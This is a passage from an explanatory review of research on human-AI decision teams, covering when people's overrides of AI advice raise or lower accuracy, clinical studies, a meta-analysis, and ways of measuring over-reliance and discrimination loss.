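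For the knee radiologists, the penalty was 11 − 1 = 10 decisions. The penalty can also be negative, which helps the team.

The theorem follows from counting decisions, so it holds for every log and no experiment could refute it. It can't explain why one group's overrides are mostly right and another's are mostly wrong. But it shows which decisions produced a gain or a loss, so researchers can test their explanations.

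### The least advice a user can accept

A limit on overriding follows from the central result. An AI that is right in 70% of cases makes errors in 30%, so on a yes-or-no question at most 30% of cases can be correct overrides. To beat the AI, a user must make fewer incorrect overrides than that, which means overriding less than 60% of the time in total and accepting more than 40%. In general, as Schoeffer and colleagues show, a team can't beat the AI if the user accepts less than this share of its advice:

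2 × AI accuracy − 100%

The limit is 40% for an AI that is 70% accurate and 80% for one that is 90% accurate. For an AI that is 95% accurate, it would be 90%, so a user who overrode the AI in one case in eight would be certain to be less accurate than the AI alone.

Accepting more advice than the limit makes a gain possible, but not necessarily likely. In the used-car experiment, the AI was right 75% of the time, so the limit was 50%. Participants accepted 69.5% of its advice but still scored 11 points lower than the AI.

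Schoeffer and colleagues also give the range of accuracy possible at each acceptance rate. The best possible score is 100% minus the gap between the AI's accuracy and the acceptance rate. The worst is the gap between their sum and 100%. If the AI is right 90% of the time, a user who accepts 95% of its advice will score between 85% and 95%. If the AI were right only 70% of the time, the same user would score between 65% and 75%. In both cases the user overrides only 5% of the advice, so the result can't differ from the AI's own accuracy by more than five points.

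### Errors on different cases

Even a perfect judge of advice who can only choose between two answers will be wrong when both are wrong. The team's highest possible accuracy is therefore 100% minus the share of cases that both partners get wrong. Ana and the AI were both wrong in ten cases, so she could have got at most 90 right.

This ceiling depends on how often the two partners err on the same cases, as well as on how accurate each one is. If a person is right 70% of the time and an AI is right 80% of the time, the ceiling could be as low as 80%. That happens when the person also gets wrong every case the AI gets wrong, and so can add nothing. If the two never err on the same case, the ceiling is 100%. If their errors are unrelated, both are wrong in 6% of cases and the ceiling is 94%, so Ana's errors and the AI's overlap more than they would by chance.

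Hemmer and colleagues illustrate the point with 25 decisions. The AI gets 13 wrong and the person gets 15 wrong, but both are wrong on only five. If the team always followed whichever partner was right, it would make only those five errors, eight fewer than the AI alone. Hemmer and colleagues call the eight avoidable errors the team's inherent potential. They call the remaining five its collaborative potential, because correcting them takes an answer that neither partner gave alone. In their example, a radiologist diagnoses a malignant tumour and an AI finds no tumour. After comparing their findings, the two might reach the correct diagnosis of a benign tumour. A team can correct such shared errors only if there are more than two options or the user sometimes rejects an answer that both partners gave.

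People and neural networks made partly different errors in a study by Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*. The study compared 145 people with five networks at sorting distorted photographs into 16 categories, such as bear, oven and truck. At least four of the five networks misclassified some pictures that all six people who judged them identified with high confidence, and the reverse happened with other pictures. The estimated correlation between two judges' confidence in each label was about 0.7 for two people and 0.65 to 0.75 for two networks, but only about 0.4 for a person and a network. A second opinion therefore added more new information when it came from the other kind of judge.

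No person in this study saw a network's answer. A statistical model combined the human and network judgements, so the results show how much accuracy a team could gain, not how much people would gain from seeing the network's answers. On the most distorted pictures, the model was right 63.6% of the time when it used only the partners' answers and 72.2% when it also used each partner's confidence. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (2025) adapts this statistical model to work with language models. The adapted model also learns from data how strongly human and machine judgements correlate.

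Steyvers and colleagues found that low correlation was not enough for a person and a network to beat both a pair of people and a pair of networks. The two also had to be fairly close in accuracy. If one partner is much better, the other's few independent successes are hard to pick out from its many errors. The researchers' model predicts a limit on this accuracy gap even when the correlation is zero. Beating both kinds of pair is a demanding standard, and the gap could probably be wider for a team that only had to beat one person and one network, each working alone.

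### Different information and different abilities

Hemmer and colleagues trace the differences between human and AI errors to two sources. One partner may have information that the other lacks, or the two may process the same information differently. The researchers ran two experiments, each varying one of these sources.

In the first, participants estimated the prices of 15 houses, then saw an AI's estimate and gave a final one. The AI knew each house's address, size and number of rooms. Some participants had only the same data, while others also saw a photograph. The average errors were:

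| | Without photograph | With photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | $251,282 | $200,510 |
| AI alone | $163,080 | $163,080 |
| Person and AI | $160,095 | $148,009 |

Without the photograph, the team's lead over the AI was too small to be statistically significant. With it, the team had a significant lead of about $15,000, although people with photographs were much worse than the AI on their own. So a weaker partner can improve a stronger one if it knows something relevant. The photographs also seem to have helped people decide when to depart from the AI's estimate, since people with photographs realised 45% of the inherent potential, compared with 34% for those without.

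The second experiment again used distorted photographs, but with two versions of an AI. Each version was wrong on four of the 15 pictures, but the researchers had trained one to do well on pictures that people find difficult. People alone were wrong about 30% of the time in both groups.

| | Ordinary AI | AI trained to complement people |
|---|---|---|
| AI's error rate | 26.7% | 26.7% |
| Cases where only the person was right | 6.4% | 24.8% |
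| Team's error rate | 24.7% | 14.6% |

Both teams were more accurate than either partner alone, but the gain over the AI was 12 percentage points with the complementary AI and two with the ordinary one. By Hemmer and colleagues' accounting, users of the complementary AI corrected its errors in 22.0% of cases and lost a net 9.9% elsewhere, mostly by rejecting correct answers. With the ordinary AI, the figures were 3.7% and 1.8%. Users of the complementary AI gained more because it made many more errors that they could correct, not because they were more careful about rejecting correct advice.

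The researchers made the two AIs equally accurate by choosing 15 pictures on which they tied. On the full set of test pictures, the complementary AI was wrong 33.8% of the time and the ordinary one 26.7%. An organisation that trained its AI this way might have to accept a less accurate AI to get a better team. Whether that is worthwhile would depend on users continuing to catch the AI's easier errors, and a session with 15 pictures provides little evidence about that.

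### Why confidence can't guarantee a gain

Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) proved in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that, without first learning from cases with known answers, there is no safe rule for following the more confident partner when the two disagree. The statistical model in the photograph study had learned from such cases, so its success does not show that following the more confident partner is safe without them.

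Their theorem concerns yes-or-no questions on which each partner gives a probability of "yes". Both partners are calibrated, so when a partner gives a probability of 90%, the answer is "yes" in exactly 90% of those cases. A strategy is any fixed rule that turns the two probabilities into a decision. Peng and colleagues call a strategy reliable if it is never less accurate than the worse partner in any setting. This is a weaker requirement than complementarity, which means beating the better partner. They proved that the only reliable strategies always follow the same partner, with an exception for cases where the other partner is completely certain.

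An invented example shows why. A person and an AI judge 200 cases, and each gives every case a probability of either 90% or 20%. The last two columns describe two possible worlds.

| Person's probability | AI's probability | Cases | "Yes" in world 1 | "Yes" in world 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 90 | 90 | 80 |
| 90% | 20% | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 20% | 90% | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 20% | 20% | 90 | 20 | 10 |

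Both partners are calibrated in both worlds, and each is right in 170 of the 200 cases (85%). When they disagree, 90% is further from 50% than 20% is, so following the more confident partner means answering "yes". Averaging the probabilities gives 55%, which also means "yes". Both rules are right 180 times in world 2, more often than either partner, but only 160 times in world 1, less often than either. The team can't tell from the probabilities which world it is in.

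The reason is that calibration describes each partner on its own. A calibrated partner's 90% forecasts are right 90% of the time overall, but may be right far less often when the other partner disagrees. A calibrated partner is guaranteed to be right whatever the other thinks only when it is certain, and even 99% confidence is not enough. Peng and colleagues therefore suggest that one partner could make the decisions while the other corrects only "obvious" errors. People who feel certain are often wrong, though, so the guarantee wouldn't carry over directly to human users.

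Campagner and colleagues describe the theorem as a limit on rules that use only the partners' overall accuracies, but it also covers rules that use each partner's confidence in each case. The theorem rules out a guarantee of complementarity in every setting, but it does not make complementarity impossible or even rare.

Peng and colleagues identify two ways around the theorem. The first is to combine partners whose errors are unrelated. If jurors are each right more often than not and make unrelated errors, a majority vote is more accurate than any single juror, but nobody can assume this of a person and an AI. The second is to learn from past cases how the partners' answers relate to the truth. In the example, a record of 20 earlier disagreements would be enough to show that the answer in world 1 is always "no". The theorem also doesn't cover a doctor who looks at a scan again after a surprising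 recommendation, because the doctor then uses more than the two original probabilities.

### Seven clinical studies

In three of the seven clinical studies that Campagner and colleagues analysed, the team was more accurate than both partners. The accuracies and rates below are calculated from their counts. "Correct advice taken" is relative AI reliance, and "right answers kept" is relative self-reliance.

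| Task | AI alone | Clinicians alone | Team | Correct advice taken | Right answers kept | d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI scans | 80.2% | 76.3% | 77.3% | 16% | 91% | 0.33 |
| Heart traces (ECG) | 70.0% | 59.3% | 66.4% | 41% | 86% | 0.83 |
| Bleeding risk in endoscopy videos | 83.5% | 73.0% | 77.9% | 37% | 85% | 0.68 |
| Inflammation of the small bowel | 80.8% | 77.7% | 80.3% | 34% | 85% | 0.62 |
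| Spine X-rays | 77.8% | 78.8% | 88.2% | 81% | 90% | 2.15 |
| Activity of ulcerative colitis | 80.0% | 82.6% | 84.2% | 34% | 78% | 0.34 |
| Colorectal lesions | 72.9% | 76.9% | 80.2% | 77% | 64% | 1.08 |

The knee radiologists mostly kept their own answers, taking correct advice in 46 of 284 cases and keeping right answers in 202 of 223. The colorectal endoscopists took correct advice much more often, in 827 of 1,078 cases, but kept their right answers in only 954 of 1,494. Although they gave up many more right answers than the radiologists did, the endoscopists with AI advice were still more accurate than either the endoscopists or the AI alone.

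In this table, the clinicians were better than the AI to begin with in all three successes and worse in all four failures. Their ability to discriminate does not separate the successes from the failures. The endoscopists succeeded and had a higher d', but the clinicians who rated ulcerative colitis also beat both partners, despite discriminating about as poorly as the knee radiologists. The clinicians who read heart traces failed with more than twice the d' of the ulcerative colitis group.

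Swapping the two groups' habits shows roughly how much this matters. If the endoscopists had treated disagreements as the knee radiologists did, and kept every answer they shared with the AI, their team would still have been more accurate than either partner alone, but only 0.3 points more accurate than the endoscopists unaided. If the radiologists had treated disagreements as the endoscopists did, they would have beaten the AI by about four points, even after the ten-decision penalty. The radiologists' habits were therefore adequate only for a team with a weaker AI than theirs.

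Some of the successes are less secure than they look in the table. The X-ray paper describes seven orthopaedists reading 12 images, which would give 84 decisions if each read every image once, but its table contains 288. Only 97 of these were disagreements, so the very high d' depends on few cases from few people. In the colitis study, more than half of the team's gain over the clinicians came from clinicians abandoning wrong answers they shared with the AI, which is odd on a yes-or-no question. In the colorectal study, the gap of at least two weeks between judgements may account for some of the changes. One of the failures was also very close. On the small bowel, the team made 21 fewer right decisions than the AI out of 4,480.

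Five of the seven studies used a simulated AI, including four that failed to achieve complementarity. Experimenters control which cases a simulated AI gets wrong, and the room for improvement depends on those errors. The two studies with real AI systems, on spine X-rays and colorectal lesions, both achieved complementarity, but two studies are too few to rule out coincidence.

### The "dominance trap"

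Campagner and colleagues attribute the four failures to a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI gradually makes people less willing to correct it. They warn that users may rely on the AI so much that they have few opportunities to catch its errors, and recommend designs that slow users down or make them answer first.

That doesn't seem to be what happened in these studies, because the clinicians with a stronger AI gave up fewer of their right answers. They kept between 85% and 91% of them when the AI's advice was incorrect, compared with 64% to 90% in the three successful studies. The knee radiologists failed to beat the AI because they made more incorrect overrides (238) than correct ones (202), so more deference would have raised their score.

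Human Correction failed in all four studies, as Campagner and colleagues report. The condition compares correct overrides with incorrect ones, so it can fail because people override too little or too much. In these data, overriding too much was a much larger problem. In the bleeding-risk study, for example, clinicians gave up 75 right answers for incorrect advice and kept 649 wrong answers against correct advice. Slowing such users down, or having them commit to an answer first, could easily make things worse.

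A more accurate AI still makes it harder for the team to beat both partners, because users have fewer errors to correct and more right answers to wrongly override. This would happen even if users' behaviour never changed. An accurate AI might also erode people's vigilance or skill over months of use, which single experiments like these can't rule out. Asking the clinicians for their own judgement before showing them the AI's advice may also have made them more stubborn than they would be at work.

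### The evidence from 106 experiments

The pattern in those seven studies, which all came from one paper, also appears in a much larger collection. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. To compare different tasks, the paper expressed each difference in performance as Hedges' g, roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation.

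| Comparison | g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Team against the person alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Team against the better partner | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Team against the better partner, when that was the AI | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| Team against the better partner, when that was the person | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |

On average, then, teams did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two partners. The improvement over people alone is not surprising. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2023) points out that many experiments give people an AI that is more accurate than they are, so they could improve just by always following it. In the last two rows, teams tended to beat both partners when the person was the better one, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

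The results varied widely, and almost all of the variation (97.7%) reflected real differences between the experiments, not chance. Vaccaro and colleagues could explain only part of it. Neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence made a significant difference. The average was −0.27 for decisions between fixed options and 0.19 for tasks in which people created something, such as a text or an image, though the second average came from only 34 results and its confidence interval included zero. The experiments date from before mid-2023, and AI systems have improved greatly since then, so the AI is probably the better partner more often now.

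Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves and when to trust the AI. They point to an experiment that used the same design, the same kind of participants and an equally accurate AI for three tasks: spotting fake hotel reviews, classifying satellite images and classifying birds. They give figures for two of them:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Team |
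|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

This explanation is plausible, but the change of sign doesn't require it. Users with fixed habits would produce one too. According to *Beyond AI advice*, whose data come from ten sets of experiments, people took correct opposing advice 34% of the time and rejected incorrect opposing advice 80% of the time. The AI alone was right in 21% of cases, and the person alone in 13%. The difference between the team and the stronger partner, the AI, is then:

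13% × 0.80 − 21% × 0.66 = 10.4% − 13.9% = −3.5 points

Now exchange the partners, so that the person alone is right in 21% of cases and the AI alone in 13%, and leave the user's habits as they were. The difference between the team and the stronger partner, now the person, is:

13% × 0.34 − 21% × 0.20 = 4.4% − 4.2% = +0.2 points

People who mostly stick to their own answers end up slightly more accurate than they would be alone, because they take some good advice. This small gain makes the team more accurate than both partners if the person was better than the AI to begin with, but leaves it less accurate than the AI if the AI was better. So when a team with a stronger human partner beats both partners, that is not in itself evidence that the person is good at judging advice.

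However, fixed habits can't explain everything. A lead of 0.2 points is too small to account for the average gain of 0.46 standard deviations. In the bird task, people with these habits who kept their answer whenever the AI agreed could have reached 82% at most, even if they and the AI had never been wrong on the same picture. The actual participants reached 90%, so they must have treated correct and incorrect advice very differently, as Vaccaro and colleagues suppose. Some participants were also given descriptions of how accurate the AI was on each type of picture. These may have helped by showing where the AI tends to fail, which two calibrated probabilities don't show.

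## The view that users should judge each piece of advice on its merits

The people in the bird experiment could reach 90% only by following the AI on some pictures and their own judgment on others. Always following one partner can't produce better results than that partner alone. Unless the user corrects errors that both partners made, the team can beat both only by choosing between them case by case. On the first of the three views of advice, the user should make this choice.

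Users can choose well between accepting and overriding advice without knowing the right answer, as long as they recognise the kinds of case in which the advice tends to be wrong. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) gives the example of a camera's automatic exposure, which is usually accurate but can fail in snow, so experienced photographers override it there. The content of the advice can also be a clue. If an AI rarely raises false alarms, a user can accept its positive findings and concentrate on checking its negative ones.

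Users who judge each piece of advice may choose badly and do worse than if they had always followed the AI or always relied on their own judgment. Researchers have often tested whether ordinary people choose well enough with an AI that was far better than its users.

### An AI matched to its users

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, listed eight earlier studies in which explanations had improved the team's performance, but the AI alone would have done better still. They wanted a fairer test, so they matched the AI's accuracy to people's. (Riedl and Weidmann later reanalysed the same experiment.)

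Participants judged whether a beer or book review was mostly positive, or answered logic questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. In pilot studies, unaided people were right on 87% of the beer reviews, 85% of the book reviews and 67% of the LSAT questions. The researchers then picked 50 unambiguous reviews of each kind on which their AI, a fine-tuned language model, was right 84% of the time. They used 20 LSAT questions, on which a similar model was right 65% of the time.

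The study recruited 1,626 online workers, with around 100 in each condition. Some worked alone. The others saw the AI's answer before giving their own, in one of these forms:

- the answer and the AI's confidence in it
- the same, with an explanation of the answer
- the same, with explanations for the two most likely answers
- an "adaptive" version, with one explanation when the AI was confident and two when it was not

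For reviews, the explanations were phrases highlighted by the AI or, in one adaptive condition, by one of the researchers. For LSAT questions, they were short arguments written by people. The researchers paid participants five cents for each correctly judged review, plus a bonus of 50 cents for scoring above 90% or a dollar for scoring above 95%. The AI was not accurate enough for participants to earn a bonus by copying it.

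On the beer reviews, people alone scored 82% and the AI alone scored 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence scored 89%, and those who also saw an explanation scored 88%, which was not significantly different. People who saw only the answer and confidence were 2.2% more accurate than unaided people on book reviews and 20.1% more accurate on LSAT questions (these are relative gains, not percentage points). On every task, all the groups with AI advice beat both unaided people and the AI alone, but none of the explanations produced a significant further gain.

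On beer reviews and LSAT questions, people who saw an explanation of the AI's answer were more accurate than the confidence-only group when the AI was right, and less accurate when it was wrong. These effects roughly cancelled out, which helps to explain the overall result. On book reviews, however, explanations raised accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could see the AI's errors on those reviews and had learned to discount its advice. Adaptive explanations made people agree less with the AI when its confidence was low, but did not make their final answers significantly more accurate.

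The experiment shows that people with ordinary skills can use AI advice to do better than either they or the AI would alone, but the standard was low. When a person and an AI are equally accurate, the cases where only the person is right are as common as those where only the AI is right. A user who keeps their answer whenever the AI agrees will then do better than either alone if they switch to correct advice even slightly more often than to incorrect advice.

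On the beer reviews, the AI's displayed confidence could account for the whole gain. The AI made eight errors in the 50 reviews, seven of them among the 25 on which it was least confident, so it was right on 96% of the other 25. Someone who followed it on those and judged the rest alone, with people's usual 82% accuracy, would score 89%, the same as the average participant in the confidence-only group. A computer could apply that rule without anyone judging the advice. The comparison is rough, because people may be less accurate than usual on the reviews on which the AI is least confident.

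Few participants described using such a rule. The researchers analysed written comments from 409 participants. Of these, 90 mentioned the AI's confidence, and only 24 described a threshold above which they tended to accept its answer. Another 102 said they had decided first and then checked the AI's answer, and 90 said they had mostly ignored it.

### Two standards for a mistake

Bansal and colleagues treat the extra acceptance of wrong answers as over-reliance. Fok and Weld call this standard outcome-graded reliance, because it grades each decision by whether the advice turned out to be correct. They prefer strategy-graded reliance, under which users should accept advice when the AI can be expected to do better than they would, and reject it otherwise.

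Their main argument concerns two loan applications that are identical in every recorded detail. The AI predicts repayment for both, but one borrower repays and the other defaults. Grading by outcome makes accepting the advice appropriate for the first and inappropriate for the second, although nobody could have told the two applications apart.

The standards can rank two users in opposite orders. In a hypothetical set of 100 such applications, 90 borrowers will repay. One loan officer accepts the AI's prediction every time. Another rejects it for ten applications picked at random. On average, one of those ten borrowers will default.

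| | Accepts all 100 | Rejects ten at random |
|---|---|---|
| Right decisions | 90 | 82 |
| Incorrect advice accepted | 10 | 9 |
| Correct advice rejected | 0 | 9 |
| Mistakes graded by strategy | 0 | 10 |

If over-reliance means accepting incorrect advice, the second officer over-relies less than the first. By the strategy standard, the first officer made no mistakes, and the second made ten, including the lucky rejection of the one default.

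Outcome grading can also lead to the wrong remedy, as Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. Suppose an AI answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. A user accepts 74 correct answers and 16 incorrect ones, and rejects the remaining six correct and four incorrect answers, so the user is right 78 times. The user would have scored 80 by accepting everything, and overriding more often without getting better at choosing which answers to override would lower the score further. Yet outcome grading could suggest that the user should accept less, because 16 of the 22 errors came from accepting wrong answers.

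When there are many possible answers, perfect outcome-graded reliance doesn't guarantee an accurate team either. Fok and Weld imagine Avery and Blake, who sort pictures into 1,000 categories with an AI that is right only 10% of the time. Both always know whether the AI is correct, and they answer for themselves when it isn't. Avery is 80% accurate alone and Blake 50%, so their teams score 82% and 55%, although both rely on the AI equally well.

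Strategy grading has its own difficulty because analysts must decide what the user should have expected. If the expectation depends only on the partners' past accuracy, the right strategy is always to follow whichever partner has been more accurate. The standard is then the same as the second view of advice, that users should defer. It supports case-by-case judgement only if the expectation also depends on features of the case or the advice, and analysts may disagree about which features a user should have noticed. Fok and Weld add that even a user who follows the strategy may do badly if they misjudge their own accuracy relative to the AI's.

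Outcome grading avoids this problem because it needs only a log with correct answers, which may be why it remains common. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) still uses it, through the measures of relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance.

The two standards suit different questions. Counts of correct and incorrect overrides are the right evidence for whether a team beat its members, because that depends only on outcomes. But grading by outcomes is too harsh when the question is whether a user could have done better, given the information they had.

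### Reliance loss and discrimination loss

Guo and colleagues turn the strategy standard into a measurement. They treat the final decision as a choice between the person's initial judgement and the AI's advice, and define four scores:

- The **rational baseline** (R₀) is the score from always following the same partner, whichever is better.
- The **rational benchmark** (R) is the score of an ideal decision-maker who knows how likely each partner is to be right, given everything visible about the case, and always follows the likelier one.
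- The **benchmark at the user's own reliance level** (Rᵐ) is the best score the ideal decision-maker could get by switching to the AI exactly as often as the user does. It ranks the disagreements by the AI's expected advantage and follows the AI from the top of the list until it has used up the user's number of switches.
- The **actual score** (B) is what the user achieved.

What they call the reliance level is the switch rate. The most that anyone could gain by choosing between the partners is R − R₀. The user's shortfall then splits into two parts, each expressed as a share of that possible gain:

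reliance loss = (R − Rᵐ) / (R − R₀)

discrimination loss = (Rᵐ − B) / (R − R₀)

Reliance loss comes from switching too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss from switching in the wrong cases.

In the invented log of 100 cases, the two users, Ana and Ben, disagreed with the AI in 30, and the AI was right in 20 of those. Suppose the disagreements were of two recognisable kinds: 20 routine cases, in which the AI was right 18 times, and ten unusual ones, in which it was right only twice. The ideal decision-maker would follow the AI in the routine cases and the person in the unusual ones. That gives 26 right answers, and the 60 cases where both partners were right bring the total to 86.

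| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Rational baseline | 80 | 80 |
| Rational benchmark | 86 | 86 |
| Switches (ideal: 20) | 15 | 16 |
| Benchmark at own reliance level | 82.0 | 82.8 |
| Actual score | 79 | 82 |
| Reliance loss | 4.0 points (67%) | 3.2 points (53%) |
| Discrimination loss | 3.0 points (50%) | 0.8 points (13%) |

Both users lose a similar amount by switching too rarely, but Ben loses much less by switching in the wrong cases. (Ana's losses add up to more than 100% because she scored below the baseline.) The signal detection measures d' and c separate the same two problems, but they don't compare the user's performance with an ideal decision-maker's or show how many right answers the user lost to each problem.

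Guo and colleagues define over-reliance and under-reliance by comparing the user's switch rate with the ideal decision-maker's, which is 67% here. That rate is ideal only for someone who can tell routine cases from unusual ones without error. Given how well Ana can actually tell good advice from bad, she would do best to switch in about 83% of disagreements. So the rate that Guo and colleagues call appropriate may be a poor target for a real user. They accept that, in practice, a measure that reduces one of the two losses will probably affect the other.

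### Three experiments reanalysed

Guo and colleagues applied the framework to three published experiments, and in each they found something that the original comparison of accuracies had missed.

The first was Lai and Tan's 2019 experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, one of the eight studies that Bansal and colleagues listed. People alone were right 51.1% of the time, barely better than guessing, compared with 87.0% for the AI and 74.6% for the team. Lai and Tan concluded that people trusted the AI more and made better decisions when they saw more information from it. They measured trust by how often people accepted the advice. Because the AI was so much more accurate than people, almost anything that raised acceptance would also have raised accuracy.

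In the reanalysis, the rational benchmark was only slightly higher than the rational baseline, so even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from the human answers. The experiment could therefore hardly have produced complementarity. Real participants scored below the baseline in all five conditions that Guo and colleagues analysed. An ideal decision-maker who switched only as often as they did would also have scored below it.

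This result fits a more general argument in *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), that the value of an AI to a particular person is what its advice adds to the information that person already has. If an AI becomes more accurate by getting better at things the person already knows, their joint decisions would improve little. In the hotel-review experiment, by contrast, people had almost nothing to add to the AI. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) provides some experimental support for the general argument, since people's accuracy improved more with an AI model that had more of the information they lacked.

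Guo and colleagues also compared two forms of help in Lai and Tan's experiment. Participants who saw the AI's overall accuracy had a similar reliance loss to those who saw a heatmap of influential words, but a smaller discrimination loss. Guo and colleagues suggest that the accuracy figure helped people tell when the AI was the better judge. It is hard to see how, because the figure was the same for every review and didn't indicate which ones the AI had got wrong. The losses are also shares of a very small possible gain, so a modest difference in accuracy between the groups would look large.

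The second reanalysis by Guo and colleagues used the LSAT questions from the experiment by Bansal and colleagues. Participants beat the baseline in every condition, as the original paper had reported, but achieved only a small part of the possible gain. They also switched to the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would have, which supports the original diagnosis of over-reliance. But the loss from over-reliance was very small. Most of the shortfall was discrimination loss, which arose because participants followed the AI on the wrong questions. Explanations did not significantly reduce either loss.

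If that is right, teaching users to trust the AI a little less would barely have helped them. Guo and colleagues recommend explanations that show where the AI tends to succeed and fail, rather than how it reached an answer. One weakness of the reanalysis is that it has no record of participants' initial judgements, because they saw the AI's answer first. For each missing judgement, Guo and colleagues had to substitute a random draw from the answers people gave to the same question, so their estimate of how often participants switched depends on simulated disagreements.

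In the third experiment, by Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton (2021), online participants read a defendant's profile, including criminal history, then estimated the probability of rearrest and gave a yes-or-no prediction. Some saw the AI's estimate with the profile, while others answered before seeing it and could then revise. In the original paper, the two groups showed no clear difference in accuracy.

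Guo and colleagues found that the judgement-first group had a lower reliance loss and a slightly higher discrimination loss. Answering first seemed to bring people's switch rate closer to the ideal without helping them recognise when the AI was right. This finding is uncertain because, in a sentence in the appendix about a second way of estimating the benchmark, Guo and colleagues attribute the improvement in reliance loss to the advice-first group instead.

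Another conclusion of the reanalysis is that people were better at giving probabilities than at giving yes-or-no predictions. Part of that difference comes from the scoring rule, which is one minus the squared error. A yes-or-no answer scores either one or zero, so guessing at random averages 0.5, while giving a probability of 50% every time, which takes no more knowledge, scores 0.75. The more convincing evidence is that advice improved people's probabilities, while their yes-or-no predictions stayed about as good as they were without it.

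### Estimating the ideal

All these losses depend on the rational benchmark, which requires knowing the chance that each partner is right in a given case. Nobody knows the true chance, so Guo and colleagues estimate it from the experiment's own data. This works well when there are only a few kinds of case and many decisions about each. But every hotel review is different, and an analyst who treats each one as its own kind of case has only that review's outcome to learn from. The "ideal" decision-maker then knows in hindsight which partner was right and never chooses the wrong one. Statisticians call this overfitting, because the estimate matches the accidents of one set of data and would fail on new cases.

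Guo and colleagues therefore treat this estimate as an upper limit on the benchmark. For a lower limit, they use a clustering algorithm to group similar cases and assume the ideal decision-maker knows only how often each partner is right in each group. More groups bring the estimate closer to the true benchmark but increase the risk of overfitting. To choose the number of groups, they form them using part of the data and check the result on the rest. They also repeat the calculations on random samples of the data to show how uncertain the results are.

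The main results for the three experiments use the upper limit. For the LSAT questions, this comes close to grading by outcome, because there were only 20 questions and the AI always gave the same answer to each. An ideal decision-maker with this knowledge would know exactly which 13 the AI got right. Some of what the reanalysis counts as discrimination loss may therefore be error that no participant could have avoided.

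The lower limit should correct for this, and Guo and colleagues report that it led to the same conclusions. But the check may be weaker than it seems for the LSAT data, where about 100 people in each condition answered the same 20 questions. If the researchers split the data by individual answers, as their description suggests, the same questions would appear in both parts. A grouping that only recorded which questions the AI got right would then pass the test. Holding back whole questions would be a better check, but 20 questions are too few to do that well. It is fairly safe to conclude that reliance loss was small compared with discrimination loss, but the size of the discrimination loss is much less certain.

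### Whether users could have known better

A more basic objection is that participants often lack the information they need to choose well. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2025), in *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful*, argue that researchers can call a decision flawed only if a perfectly rational person could have worked out the best response from what participants received. Participants must know the possible answers and how the researchers will score those answers. They must also have enough information to work out how likely each outcome is, given what they see on the screen.

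In one of their examples, a participant decides whether to book a flight that may be delayed. Booking earns 50 cents if the flight is punctual and loses a dollar if it is late. Declining loses 50 cents if the flight is punctual and earns 80 cents if it is late. If the chance of a delay is 40%, booking loses 10 cents on average and declining earns 2 cents. The best decision is therefore to decline, even though the flight will probably be on time. A researcher who counted only correct predictions would mark this decision wrong 60% of the time.

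In another version of the example, participants lose the same amount for either kind of error and know that the AI is right 80% of the time. They don't know how often flights are late, and the screen shows the model's confidence in its prediction without saying exactly which probability this is. The imaginary researchers find that people who see explanations accept more incorrect advice, and conclude that explanations cause over-reliance. Hullman and colleagues reply that even a perfectly rational participant could not have worked out when to accept the advice. If participants guessed differently about the missing information, the differences in their behaviour are little evidence of how well they reasoned.

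Hullman and colleagues examined 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions published between 2018 and 2021 to see how common the problem is. Their standard applied to 39 of the studies, all of which drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions.

| Did participants have enough information to find the best response? | Studies |
|---|---|
| Yes, in every condition | 7 |
| Yes, in some conditions | 3 |
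| No | 25 |
| Too little reported to tell | 4 |

Only seven of the 39 studies clearly paid participants by the same scoring rule used to judge their answers, and 14 paid everyone the same whatever they answered. Another common fault was telling people the AI's accuracy on one set of cases and then showing them cases where its accuracy was different. Researchers can easily do this by accident when they select extra AI errors to study how people respond to them.

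Lai and Tan's experiment gave participants enough information in only some of its conditions. The experiment by Bansal and colleagues was one of the seven that did so in every condition. The paper measures performance by average accuracy, but the pay for reviews included bonuses for passing 90% and 95%. A participant who copied the AI's answers was sure to miss both bonuses, so it could make sense to try a few doubtful overrides for a chance of passing 90%, even if they were likely to lower the participant's score slightly. Some overrides that look like poor judgement may therefore have been reasonable responses to the pay.

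The objection also limits what discrimination loss can show. Hullman and Hartline helped develop the framework by Guo and colleagues, and in their paper with Kale they recommend recording a person's own prediction and treating the final decision as a choice between that and the AI's. But the ideal decision-maker in the framework knows how often each partner is right in each kind of case, and participants usually don't. A large discrimination loss therefore shows how much better the team could do if its user had that knowledge. It is not evidence that the user reasoned badly with the knowledge they had.

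Hullman and colleagues still see a use for simpler experiments. If people randomly assigned to receive AI advice are more accurate than people without it, the advice helped, even if they were told little about the AI. That may be all a hospital needs to know when deciding whether to introduce a system. But if the hospital also expects its doctors to override the AI at the right moments, it has to give them a way to learn when the AI is likely to be wrong. Hullman and colleagues suggest showing people a sample of past cases with the AI's predictions and the correct answers, or giving feedback after each decision. They warn that people learn little from any single case, so feedback alone would take many decisions to work.

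## The view that users should defer to the more accurate partner

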